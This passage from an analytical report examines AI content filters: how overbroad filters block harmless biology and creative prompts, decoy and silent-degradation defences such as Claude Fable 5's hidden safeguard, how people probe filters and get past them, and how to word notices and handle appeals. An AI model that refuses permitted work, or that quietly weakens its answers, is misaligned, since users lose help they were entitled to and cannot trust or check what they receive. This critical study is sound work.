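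Soosahabi and Namsani accept that chatbots may still need clear refusals, and suggest that decoys may suit systems where agents deal only with other agents, so no person would be confused. But decoys can also confuse honest agents, as misleading partial results did in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments. An agent that accepts a decoy might also act on it before anyone notices.

### Saving decoys for repeat offenders

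An operator could refuse openly at first and send decoys only to senders whose prompts the filter has flagged several times. Soosahabi and Namsani also see decoys as a response to a pattern of malicious prompts. Li and colleagues' system gathers evidence over a conversation, giving recent turns more weight, and then chooses whether to monitor, delay, mislead, refuse or escalate.

Waiting for several flags before sending misleading replies would spare most honest users. Suppose someone sends 20 legitimate prompts and the filter wrongly flags 1% of such prompts at random. The chance of at least one flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is 0.1%. If the filter is good, an attack tool would usually trigger three flags within its first few attempts.

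Real false positives aren't random, though. A security researcher may trigger the filter every day, and a developer's faulty template may trigger it on every request. These people would be the most likely to receive decoys, and they most need to know why their prompts fail. Many users can share one developer account, so the operator would have to count flags for each user separately. A simple counter would also treat the purchasing employee as an attacker if the employee tried the supplier's quotation three times, so the operator should count only flags on text that the sender wrote.

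The delay also weakens the defence. A prober still learns from the early refusals and can spread attempts over several accounts. The switch from refusals to decoys may also give the decoys away, because a service that refuses three times and then suddenly becomes helpful looks suspicious. Li and colleagues use their coordinating component partly to prevent such contradictions.

An operator with enough evidence to justify a decoy could instead suspend the account or ask a person to review it. A suspended attacker knows to open another account, whereas a deceived one may waste more time on the first. But an honest customer can appeal against a suspension, and can't appeal against a decoy without knowing they received one.

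## What does a block notice do for legitimate users?

The value of a notice to honest senders depends partly on how many blocks fall on legitimate prompts.

### How many blocked prompts are legitimate

If a good filter catches 95% of malicious prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, about nine in ten of its blocks will still fall on legitimate prompts when only 1 prompt in 1,000 is malicious. That share falls quickly as attacks become more common.

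If 1 prompt in 10 is malicious, this filter blocks 9,500 malicious prompts and 900 legitimate ones out of every 100,000 prompts, so only about 9% of its blocks are legitimate prompts. In general, if *m* is the malicious share of prompts, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, the legitimate share of blocks is

*f*(1 − *m*) / (*f*(1 − *m*) + *cm*).

| Malicious prompts | Malicious prompts blocked, per 100,000 | Legitimate prompts blocked, per 100,000 | Legitimate share of blocks |
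|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |

An assistant behind a company login probably belongs near the top of this table, and a free public service under heavy attack near the bottom.

Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of blocks that fall on legitimate prompts. With 1 malicious prompt in 1,000, that share would still be 91% for a filter that caught every attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lower it to 51%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of risky medical questions, includes a filter with a false positive rate that low, but recommends it only as an addition to other defences.

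On difficult test prompts, filters have error rates well above 1%. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced filters in *TRACE*, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, if 1 in 1,000 prompts were malicious, 99% of blocked prompts would be legitimate.

The honest share is probably higher among people than among prompts, because a prober may send hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, while most honest users will see a block only occasionally. The calculation also counts prompts like the purchasing employee's as malicious, because of the supplier's quotation. These shares don't measure harm, and one successful attack could do more harm than annoying 999 users. But where attacks are rare, an operator who words every notice for attackers is mostly writing to honest users.

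### Ordinary questions that triggered a filter

In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 posted screenshots of blocked biology questions. According to NDTV Profit (2026), one user asked how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, another asked about mitochondria, and a third asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer and a notice that "Fable's safeguards flagged this message". The notice also said that the safeguards were deliberately broad and might flag safe, routine work.

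That notice admitted that the block might be a mistake and didn't accuse anyone. Users were angry anyway, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Screenshots on social media are a poor sample of opinion, but they suggest that careful wording can't make up for a filter that blocks school biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked requests fell back to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new filter still catches what it should, most of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The company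 says some false positives will remain because it still blocks some low-risk requests as a safety margin.

Rewording the caterpillar question probably wouldn't have helped, since the filter was blocking nearly the whole subject. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Fable 5 labelled four harmless creative prompts as cyber content and kept doing so over several attempts. OpenAI's image generator refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. But the researchers got past some of the refusals in their tests by trying again, and others by adding that the content was fictional. A storywriter who sees only the label `cyber` can't tell whether to resend the prompt, clarify it or give up.

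### How people react to refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a reason makes a refusal more acceptable. The researchers showed each of 599 adults in the United States an AI system's replies to 18 general questions, which they had prepared in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the replies that weren't refusals were correct, and the other half contained invented errors.

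A bare refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question." The explained version added that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Participants | Refusals out of 18 | Average satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 121 | 0 | – |
| Few, unexplained | 120 | 2 | 1.23 |
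| Few, explained | 120 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many, unexplained | 120 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many, explained | 118 | 4 | 1.41 |

Explaining refusals raised participants' satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were infrequent. When they were frequent, the increase was 0.18 points, which could be chance. Even when refusals were infrequent and explained, satisfaction was below 2 out of 5. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones.

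Several expected effects didn't appear. Participants rated the system about the same overall in all five conditions, and explanations didn't improve the rating. Participants also didn't think a system's answers were more accurate because it sometimes refused, so an operator can't count on refusals to earn a reputation for caution.

Nahar and colleagues also measured participants' need for closure, meaning how strongly they want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did, on a five-point scale. People with an average or low need showed no clear difference. A high need for closure didn't make individual refusals less satisfying compared with answers or change how much an explanation helped, but these participants saw less difference in accuracy between correct and invented answers.

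Most users of a well-tuned filter would see far fewer than two blocks in 18 prompts, so the infrequent condition probably represents them better. A biology teacher using Fable 5 in July might have seen many more blocks. Fewer false positives would have helped that teacher more than better explanations.

### Partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of replies. Its 480 participants, also from the United States, each rated eight replies. Every question was innocent by itself, but participants were given a role that supplied a harmless or harmful motive. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. One group got refusals only in harmful roles and full answers in harmless ones. The other group got the reverse, so they experienced false positives.

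The averages below, on scales from 1 to 7, follow from the study's regression results.

| Reply | Satisfaction, harmless role | Satisfaction, harmful role | Transparency, both roles | Frustration, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
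| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

When the chatbot gave a reason for its decision, satisfaction among people in harmless roles rose from 1.7 to 2.5, but a partial answer raised it to 4.1. The reason helped mainly by making the chatbot seem more open about the decision.

A bare refusal also bothered people in harmless roles more than people in harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite from individual terms in their regression. But role and reply type together determine each participant's group, so the regression can't separate those terms, and only the combined averages are meaningful.

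The assigned role had almost no effect on satisfaction by itself (effect size η² = 0.00). How well the reply matched expectations had the largest effect (η² = 0.73). Participants' views on whether the chatbot had behaved ethically also depended much more on the type of reply (η² = 0.22) than on the role (η² = 0.0004). Participants were acting out these roles, so someone with a real deadline or grievance might react differently.

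The partial answers in the study came close to silent blocks: they looked cooperative but were deliberately vague, and they never mentioned that anything was missing. Participants rated them slightly more transparent than refusals with a reason, perhaps because they didn't realise the chatbot was holding something back. The study supports giving people whatever general information is safe, but it doesn't show that they would prefer not to be told when something is left out. It didn't test a partial answer with a clear note about the omission, which is what Google's assistant gives when it leaves out a malicious file.

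### Wording that blames the user

The reason given for a refusal can also sound like an accusation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful prompts each and classified the refusals by the reason they gave. About 70% gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or wrong, which puts the blame on the user. Another 6% referred to the system's own rules, 1% referred to a lack of ability, and 23% gave no reason. In the OpenAI and Anthropic models studied, the share of refusals with an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to 0–4% in early 2026.

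Moral criticism may suit someone who really is asking for help with a violent crime, but it suits other people much less. Even on suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals criticised the request, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. The study didn't measure how users felt about the criticism.

If a filter blocks a harmless question by mistake, a notice that gives a moral reason for the block also insults the user. A preset notice can easily avoid this by describing what the system did. "Our filter stopped this message" is accurate even if the filter was wrong, whereas the phrase "Malicious Prompt" in CrowdStrike's standard banner may describe the sender's text falsely.

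### Do these findings apply to filters?

All three studies concern refusals in conversation, so applying their findings to notices from a separate filter is an inference that calls for caution. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the stated reason for refusing was missing information and had nothing to do with safety. Li and colleagues encountered filter blocks in 2% of cases but set them aside as the barest kind of refusal, not written in the model's voice.

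*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* compares refusals from a filter with refusals from the model itself. When a filter blocked a risky medical question, the user got a standard refusal with no clinical guidance. Without the filter, the model might have declined and still given useful advice. Adding a filter can therefore make refusals worse for patients, even when blocking the question was correct.

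*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real notices by examining the moderation policies of 14 consumer AI tools and what users experience when the tools enforce them. It is useful background, but it doesn't include a controlled comparison of notices.

The largest body of evidence comes from social media. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025 in which moderators on the discussion site Reddit had removed a user's content. Users complied more and withdrew less from posting after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators, which is mildly encouraging for automated notices. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones.

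These are correlations, and bots may well handle simpler cases than people do. The researchers counted users as compliant if they kept posting and moderators rarely had to intervene again. Someone who had learned to evade the moderators would also fit that definition. Because everyone in the data received a message, the study can't show whether a notice works better than no notice.

### Warnings and appeals

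In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes receiving a cyber abuse warning that lacked detail. The developer had used Codex to build a tool for exporting account records from their own platform. Codex wrote the code without objection, but the warning arrived about a day later. An appeal failed, and the reply didn't identify the prompt, the policy or what to avoid in future. OpenAI staff called the request for clearer information useful but gave no date for a change.

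*My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* describes the case of another developer, horiyuko157, who had apparently used Codex only to write and edit web pages. A staff member guessed that an editing program the developer had built might have resembled misuse, recommended an appeal, and warned that details of the detection might not be available even if the developer appealed.

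Nobody outside OpenAI can check either account. Both concern warnings sent after a flag, with no mention of a blocked prompt. A block notice usually appears straight after the prompt that caused it, so the sender can tell which prompt was probably responsible. A warning that arrives a day later needs to identify the request, because the developer may have sent hundreds more since.

Even a detailed notice is of limited use if the appeal process doesn't work. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user received an error message with the category (sexual content), a request ID and instructions to contact OpenAI's help site about mistakes. The user reported finding no way to appeal there.

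The outcome of an appeal needs an explanation too. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of people who work on content moderation, described appeals that end with the platform either restoring the content or confirming the violation. Either way, the user does not learn which rule was at issue, so even someone who wins the appeal may trigger the same filter again.

OpenAI asks people who report repeated mistakes to include the exact message, the request ID, the model, the time and time zone, and a short description with sensitive details removed. An application could save users some work by putting everything except the description into the notice, ready to copy. OpenAI also offers a thumbs-down button but warns that using it doesn't immediately lift extra checks on an account, so a notice shouldn't present a feedback button as an appeal.

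### What a useful notice contains

These cases, and the broken conversations that silent blocks cause, point to five things that an honest sender needs.

| Content | What the sender can do with it | What a prober gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a block occurred | Stop waiting, and stop assuming that the model read the text | Usually little, since the missing answer shows it anyway |
| Which part it affected | Remove or replace that part and keep the rest | More if the prober wrote several of the parts |
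| Whether rephrasing is worthwhile | Choose between resending, clarifying and giving up | Depends on how the operator decides |
| How to appeal | Get a mistake corrected | Almost nothing about the filter |
| A reference number | Let support staff find the case | Nothing, if the number is random |

The purchasing employee's notice could read: "We didn't pass Hartley's email to the assistant because it contains hidden instructions. Rewording your message won't help, but you can type in the facts you need. If you think this is a mistake, contact the IT help desk and quote reference 48213." It gives no score and doesn't quote the hidden text.

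A block notice can stay short if it includes a reference number, because support staff can use the number to look up the details and decide how much to share. Appeals also give the operator examples of false positives. If a filter wrongly blocked 999 of every 100,000 prompts and one in 20 of those senders appealed, staff would have about 50 appeals to review.

### Does advice on rephrasing help probers?

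Advice on rephrasing is the hardest of the five to defend, because it also reaches people probing the system. But learning only that rephrasing might work gives a prober at most one extra bit of information, and most probers would try it anyway. Honest users often don't know they can rephrase.

The risk grows if the advice depends on the filter's score, because the advice then reveals roughly what the score was. The operator should therefore base the advice on the cause of the block. After a timeout, the notice should tell the sender to resend the same text. If the purpose of a request is unclear, it should ask the sender to explain it. If the operator doesn't allow the subject at all, it should say that rewording won't help.

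Telling the sender which words to change would help probers much more. OpenAI avoids this by publishing the same general advice for everyone. It suggests that people doing security work describe the defensive result they want and leave out attack details they don't need. A prober could disguise a malicious request the same way, but leaving out the attack details would also tend to make the answer less useful for an attack. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

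Rewording a blocked request can also count against an honest user. OpenAI's extra checks on an account can last longer if its systems detect new activity that looks risky, so someone who rewords a request five times might prolong them. Ignoring all repeated attempts would fix this, but people probing the filter also reword and retry. A reasonable compromise would be not to count the first reworded attempt and to warn the sender that further ones may extend the checks. Security researchers and others whose normal work triggers the filter every day would still need approved access.

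## Should a provider ever intervene without telling the user?

In June 2026 Anthropic hid one of the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 from the people it affected. After a public outcry, the company reversed the decision within two days and explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Providers rarely explain such choices, so the case is a good test of the arguments for and against intervening without telling the user.

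### One hidden safeguard among four

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. In the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's output) would trigger the new filters. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer these requests instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

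A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with each major model. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building infrastructure for training across many machines or designing AI chips. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the passage was on page 13 of the 319-page card. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a launch-day report, covers the three announced subjects but not the fourth.

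Press accounts differ on what happened to the affected requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the requests went to a less capable model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 itself gave deliberately weakened answers.

Goldman was right. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, quotes the original wording: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still describes the first safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Quiroz-Gutierrez's description fits the safeguard that replaced it.

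The original passage gave three examples of how Anthropic might weaken an answer. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model received it, add steering vectors (patterns that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction) to the model's internal calculations, or fine-tune a small set of extra parameters to make the model worse at certain tasks. In each case the sender would get an ordinary-looking answer from the model they had chosen, so this was a silent block.

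Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Late on Wednesday Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its apps now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as they do for cybersecurity and biology.

Two days later Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether, for a different reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity filter. The model returned on July 1.

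### Why Anthropic hid it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces most of Anthropic's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company wrote, "Invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly", and said this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

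Anthropic says its cybersecurity filter, like the biology filter, deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the filter usually reaches only this band, and the dangerous requests stay blocked. But the margin also blocks honest users' requests that fall within it. If people probing the filter get no signal to guide them, the provider can presumably make the margin much thinner and block fewer harmless requests.

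Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000. For the visible filters, it said only that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but the visible filters affected far more people. The day after the launch, the journalist behind *Understanding AI* asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8.

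The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this part of the argument, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible downgrade gives everyone an "oracle" for what triggers the filter, so the provider has to block much more to compensate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that weakened answers are hard to score. An automated attack like AISI's has to detect whether each attempt was blocked, and "slightly worse code" is a much less useful signal than a refusal.

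If silent intervention protects so well, why did Anthropic not use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons? The essay raises the same question, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover it. One possible reason is that a weakened answer still gives some help, which may be tolerable when a rival is building a language model but not when someone is building a weapon.

Intervening silently may also work worst against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards were meant to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips, among other things. A commenter on the essay argued that a state-backed team would learn to recognise the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another commenter doubted this, because a team that had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare them with.

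Neither commenter offered evidence. Hackett and Garraghan's experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested refusals, whose structure and wording often revealed the filter. But a well-funded laboratory can at least run the same task hundreds of times and measure the results, which a doctoral student usually can't.

### A failed experiment or a weakened answer?

Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for a new training method, and the trained model performs badly. The idea may be wrong, the code may contain an ordinary mistake, or the safeguard may have weakened the answer. The researcher may abandon a good idea unless a visible fallback lets them immediately rule the safeguard in or out as the cause.

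The size of this problem depends on who is asking. Suppose that ordinary answers fail 20% of the time and weakened ones 60% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. If *s* is the share of a person's requests that the safeguard affects, the chance that a failed answer was a weakened one is

0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)).

At Anthropic's average of 0.03% of requests, the safeguard would cause about one failure in 1,100, so most users could safely ignore the possibility. But Anthropic expected the effects to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least around 30% of their requests. They probably send far more, which would lower the share, but even at 10% the safeguard would cause one failure in four.

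The researcher also cannot tell which group they belong to. Many people who study AI safety train models or examine how they work, which can look a lot like frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that when its author asked friends in the field whether the safeguard would affect their work, almost none could tell, and they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result.

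Hidden safeguards can also distort benchmark results, and critics worried that the secrecy would prevent academics from testing the model properly. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials, which probably explains most of the gap. An outside tester could also count visible fallbacks, but a hidden safeguard would make the model look less capable than it is.

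Deliberately weakening a model can also have side effects that users would struggle to diagnose. Anthropic says early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which led to apparent distress. The company then tracked measures of apparent distress and found they were no higher in the released version than in the model without the safeguard. If a later update had caused similar reasoning failures, customers would have had no reason to connect them with a safeguard.

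Hidden false positives are also much harder to correct, because users can't complain about a block they don't know about. Users could see Fable 5's biology fallbacks and posted screenshots of them, and in August Anthropic retrained that filter, though the complaints may not have caused the retraining, since Anthropic had planned improvements from the start. The provider could also widen a hidden safeguard over time, and users would notice only that the model seemed to be getting worse.

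Users can't rely on the quality of an answer to reveal a change, either. After the reversal, another commenter on the essay reported asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and getting an answer from Opus 4.8. The answer was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice. Checking a published proof seems very different from building a rival model, so this was probably one of the extra false positives that Anthropic had warned users to expect from the visible version.

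### Publishing a policy and reporting an event

Anthropic published its policy for the safeguard, with examples of the subjects covered and an estimate of how often it would apply. But it did not tell users whether the safeguard had affected a particular answer.

A published policy on interventions helps people decide whether to use a product and lets outsiders debate the rule. Notice of a specific intervention helps the affected user judge whether to trust a particular answer. Without that notice, even a researcher who has read the full 319-page system card can't know whether the code on their screen is the model's best work.

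If a provider publishes its policy on intervening but doesn't tell users when it intervenes, suspicion can spread well beyond the people affected. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of requests does more damage than a visible one affecting 0.3% if it leads people to worry about 3% of their requests and makes half of all organisations suspicious. These figures are illustrative, but the argument is convincing. The worst outcome of the visible safeguard is an answer from Opus 4.8, which is still a good model. With a hidden safeguard, anyone working on machine learning has to wonder whether it caused each odd result.

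If a provider keeps such a policy secret, a former employee, a leaked document or a careful benchmark could expose it later, and the provider would then have no disclosure to point to. Anthropic disclosed its policy on page 13, and without that page there might have been no outcry. It got little credit for the disclosure, partly because of the placement. The launch announcement listed three subjects that its filters covered and promised to inform users. The promise was literally true of those subjects, but a reader could reasonably assume that it applied to every such safeguard.

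Mowshowitz partly defends Anthropic, pointing out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects without saying so in each answer. But a limit created in training is part of the model that everyone uses, so reviewers can find it and customers can plan around it. The hidden safeguard applied only to requests that a filter had selected, so two people using the same model could get different levels of help without knowing it.

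Lambert had asked in *Interconnects* why Anthropic didn't use a filter to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did for biology. The company adopted that solution a day later. Lambert welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether, an objection that would apply however clearly the company announced the rule.

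Intervening without telling the user is easier to justify against a particular account with a record of attacks than against everyone who asks about a certain subject. With a known attacker, a decoy response might waste their time. A rule based on subject matter will always cover some honest people, who can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

### How OpenAI reported its model switches

OpenAI has also changed the model behind an answer, and its notices have become clearer over time. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* quotes Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explaining that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a model designed to handle them with more care. The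 system decided this message by message, and users could not turn off the switching.

Turley added that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". This is a weak form of notice, because only users who already suspect a switch will ask. The system also chose a model for each message, so the model that answered their question might not have been the one that wrote the previous reply.

OpenAI's motive differed from Anthropic's, because the second model was meant to give a better answer. There is also a reasonable case for discretion, since someone who has just written about a bereavement may not want a banner saying their message was flagged as sensitive. But showing the model's name next to each answer would have revealed the switch without labelling the user.

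In early 2026 OpenAI began sending suspected cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers, only the test version of its command-line tool showed a notice of the switch, and the company expected to add notices to its other tools within days. Developers using the API could check their logs to see which model had answered. The safeguard therefore reached some users before the notice did, and at first a developer whose request was wrongly flagged might have spent hours wondering why the model was performing worse.

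With GPT-5.6, Codex users decide whether to retry with a weaker model. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently, but only for "this control", meaning the retry button, so the promise doesn't rule out silent routing elsewhere.

| Intervention | Where the provider disclosed the policy | What the user learned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Launch announcement and system card | That Opus 4.8 had answered |
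| Fable 5: frontier AI development, June 9 version | System card only | Nothing |
| Fable 5: frontier AI development, revised version | System card and public statement | That Opus 4.8 had answered |
| GPT-4o: sensitive conversations | Public statements | The model's name, if the user asked |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: suspected cyber activity | Developer guide | A notice in some tools at first; otherwise the model's name in API logs |
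| GPT-5.6 in Codex: retry with a faster model | Help page | A choice before any switch |

Of these six, only the original Fable 5 safeguard gave users no way to find out about the intervention. It was also the only one that deliberately made the chosen model's answer worse. In the other five, an identifiable model produced the answer, so the provider could name it.

### What the law requires

No general rule in the European Union or the United States requires an AI service to tell a user each time a filter blocks a prompt. The closest rule is Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

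Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users, such as social networks. When such a service restricts a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual basis, any use of automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. The duty applies when the service removes content or makes it less visible, including by "shadow banning", which means hiding someone's posts without telling them. It also applies when the service suspends payments, accounts or services.

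Article 14 of the same law separately requires online intermediaries to describe their moderation rules and tools, including any automated decision-making, in their terms and conditions. A social network therefore owes its users both a description of its policy in advance and a notice when it acts. Under that standard, a passage in a system card would not have been enough.

It is doubtful whether Article 17 applies to chatbots. The provider stores users' conversations, which resembles hosting, but it also generates the answers, which a traditional host does not. Even if a chatbot counts as a hosting service, blocking a prompt doesn't fit the article's list of restrictions well. No one else could see the prompt, so the filter hasn't reduced its visibility. The article fits better when a provider suspends an account or takes down a chat that a user has shared through a public link. Withdrawing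 one model from an account, as OpenAI does for some suspicious cybersecurity activity, is borderline because it could count as suspending part of the service.

Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam, often spread through bots or fake accounts. The exception wouldn't help an AI provider much. Someone who sends 660,000 prompts to probe a filter is high-volume and may be deceptive, but the prompts are not commercial content. A provider that wanted to stay silent would have to argue that Article 17 doesn't apply to its filter. Still, European lawmakers did accept silence towards one narrow group of abusers while requiring explanations for everyone else.

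The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act require a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but they don't require a notice when a filter changes or withholds an answer.

Consumer law reaches further because it covers products that are secretly worse than buyers expect. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to omit important information that the average consumer needs to make a purchasing decision. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly counts as omitting it, so a disclosure on page 13 of a technical document might not protect the seller. The price would strengthen a customer's case, because Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models and people paid the difference for its greater ability.

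A complaint would still face two difficulties. First, a court might find that the information would not have changed an average consumer's decision, because the safeguard affected very few requests and an average consumer doesn't build training infrastructure. Second, the directive protects consumers, but most of the people affected were probably working for companies or universities, which depend more on their contracts.

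Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive, sets minimum standards for digital services sold to consumers. A seller can fall below the standard that consumers would reasonably expect only if it specifically tells the consumer about the shortfall and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it. Publishing a system card would not meet that condition. It is harder to say whether a safeguard against building rival models falls below reasonable expectations, because Anthropic's terms already prohibited that use.

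In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, including misleading omissions. Its case against AT&T is a useful comparison. AT&T sold "unlimited" mobile data plans but slowed customers down after they had used a certain amount of data in a month. The commission sued in 2014, arguing that AT&T had not adequately disclosed this. In 2019, AT&T agreed to pay $60 million and to disclose such limits prominently. French regulators took a similar view in 2020, when Apple agreed to pay €25 million for failing to tell iPhone owners that software updates could slow down phones with old batteries.

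Both cases concerned poor disclosure of a policy, and neither established a general duty to notify customers every time a company slowed their service. A provider that prominently disclosed that it used hidden safeguards would therefore probably satisfy much of consumer law without telling users which answers it had weakened. But if a company has promised to tell users whenever a filter acts, letting the filter act silently could make that promise deceptive.

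## How can a system inform honest users and still slow down probing?

An operator can tell senders plainly that a prompt was blocked and still make probing slow or expensive. Getting past a good filter can take hundreds of thousands of prompts, while most honest users see only an occasional block. Measures based on the number of blocked prompts therefore mainly affect probers, no matter how much the notice explains.

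| Measure | Effect on a prober | Cost to honest users | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging for blocks | Every attempt costs money | Small, except for long prompts and repeated errors | Indirect, from email and model copying |
| Account limits | The account slows down or stops working | High for people whose work often triggers the filter | Mostly reasoning |
| Monitoring across accounts | Extra accounts help less | A delay for about 1% of requests | Tests on simulated traffic |
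| Verified access | None directly | Identity checks and waiting | Programme rules, but no results |
| Categories instead of scores | Less to learn from each reply | Almost none | Experiments on copying models |
| Delayed notices | Fewer attempts per day | Waiting and confusion | Reasoning only |
| Fuller reasons for administrators | Fewer details for anonymous senders | Users have to ask someone | Reasoning only |

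### Charging for blocked prompts

Anthropic charges developers for some requests that Claude's classifiers block before the model has written anything. The developer pays if the refusal category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`. Refusals in the `cyber` and `general_harms` categories, or with no category, are free. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the three charged categories because it measures few false positives in them, as of September 2026. Free refusals still count against the developer's rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time.

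Suppose each prompt is 1,000 tokens long and the price is $5 per million tokens, so each blocked prompt costs the sender half a cent. A prober who sends 100,000 blocked prompts pays $500, while an honest user with three false positives pays 1.5 cents. A search as long as AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers would cost up to $3,300, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company or a government.

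Charging for blocked prompts is fair only if the filter is accurate. Silicon Canals reported that in June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards on Fable 5 were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives in biology. If blocked prompts had carried a charge then, people asking about caterpillars and mitochondria would have paid it. Anthropic retrained the biology filter in August and later described the category as having few false positives.

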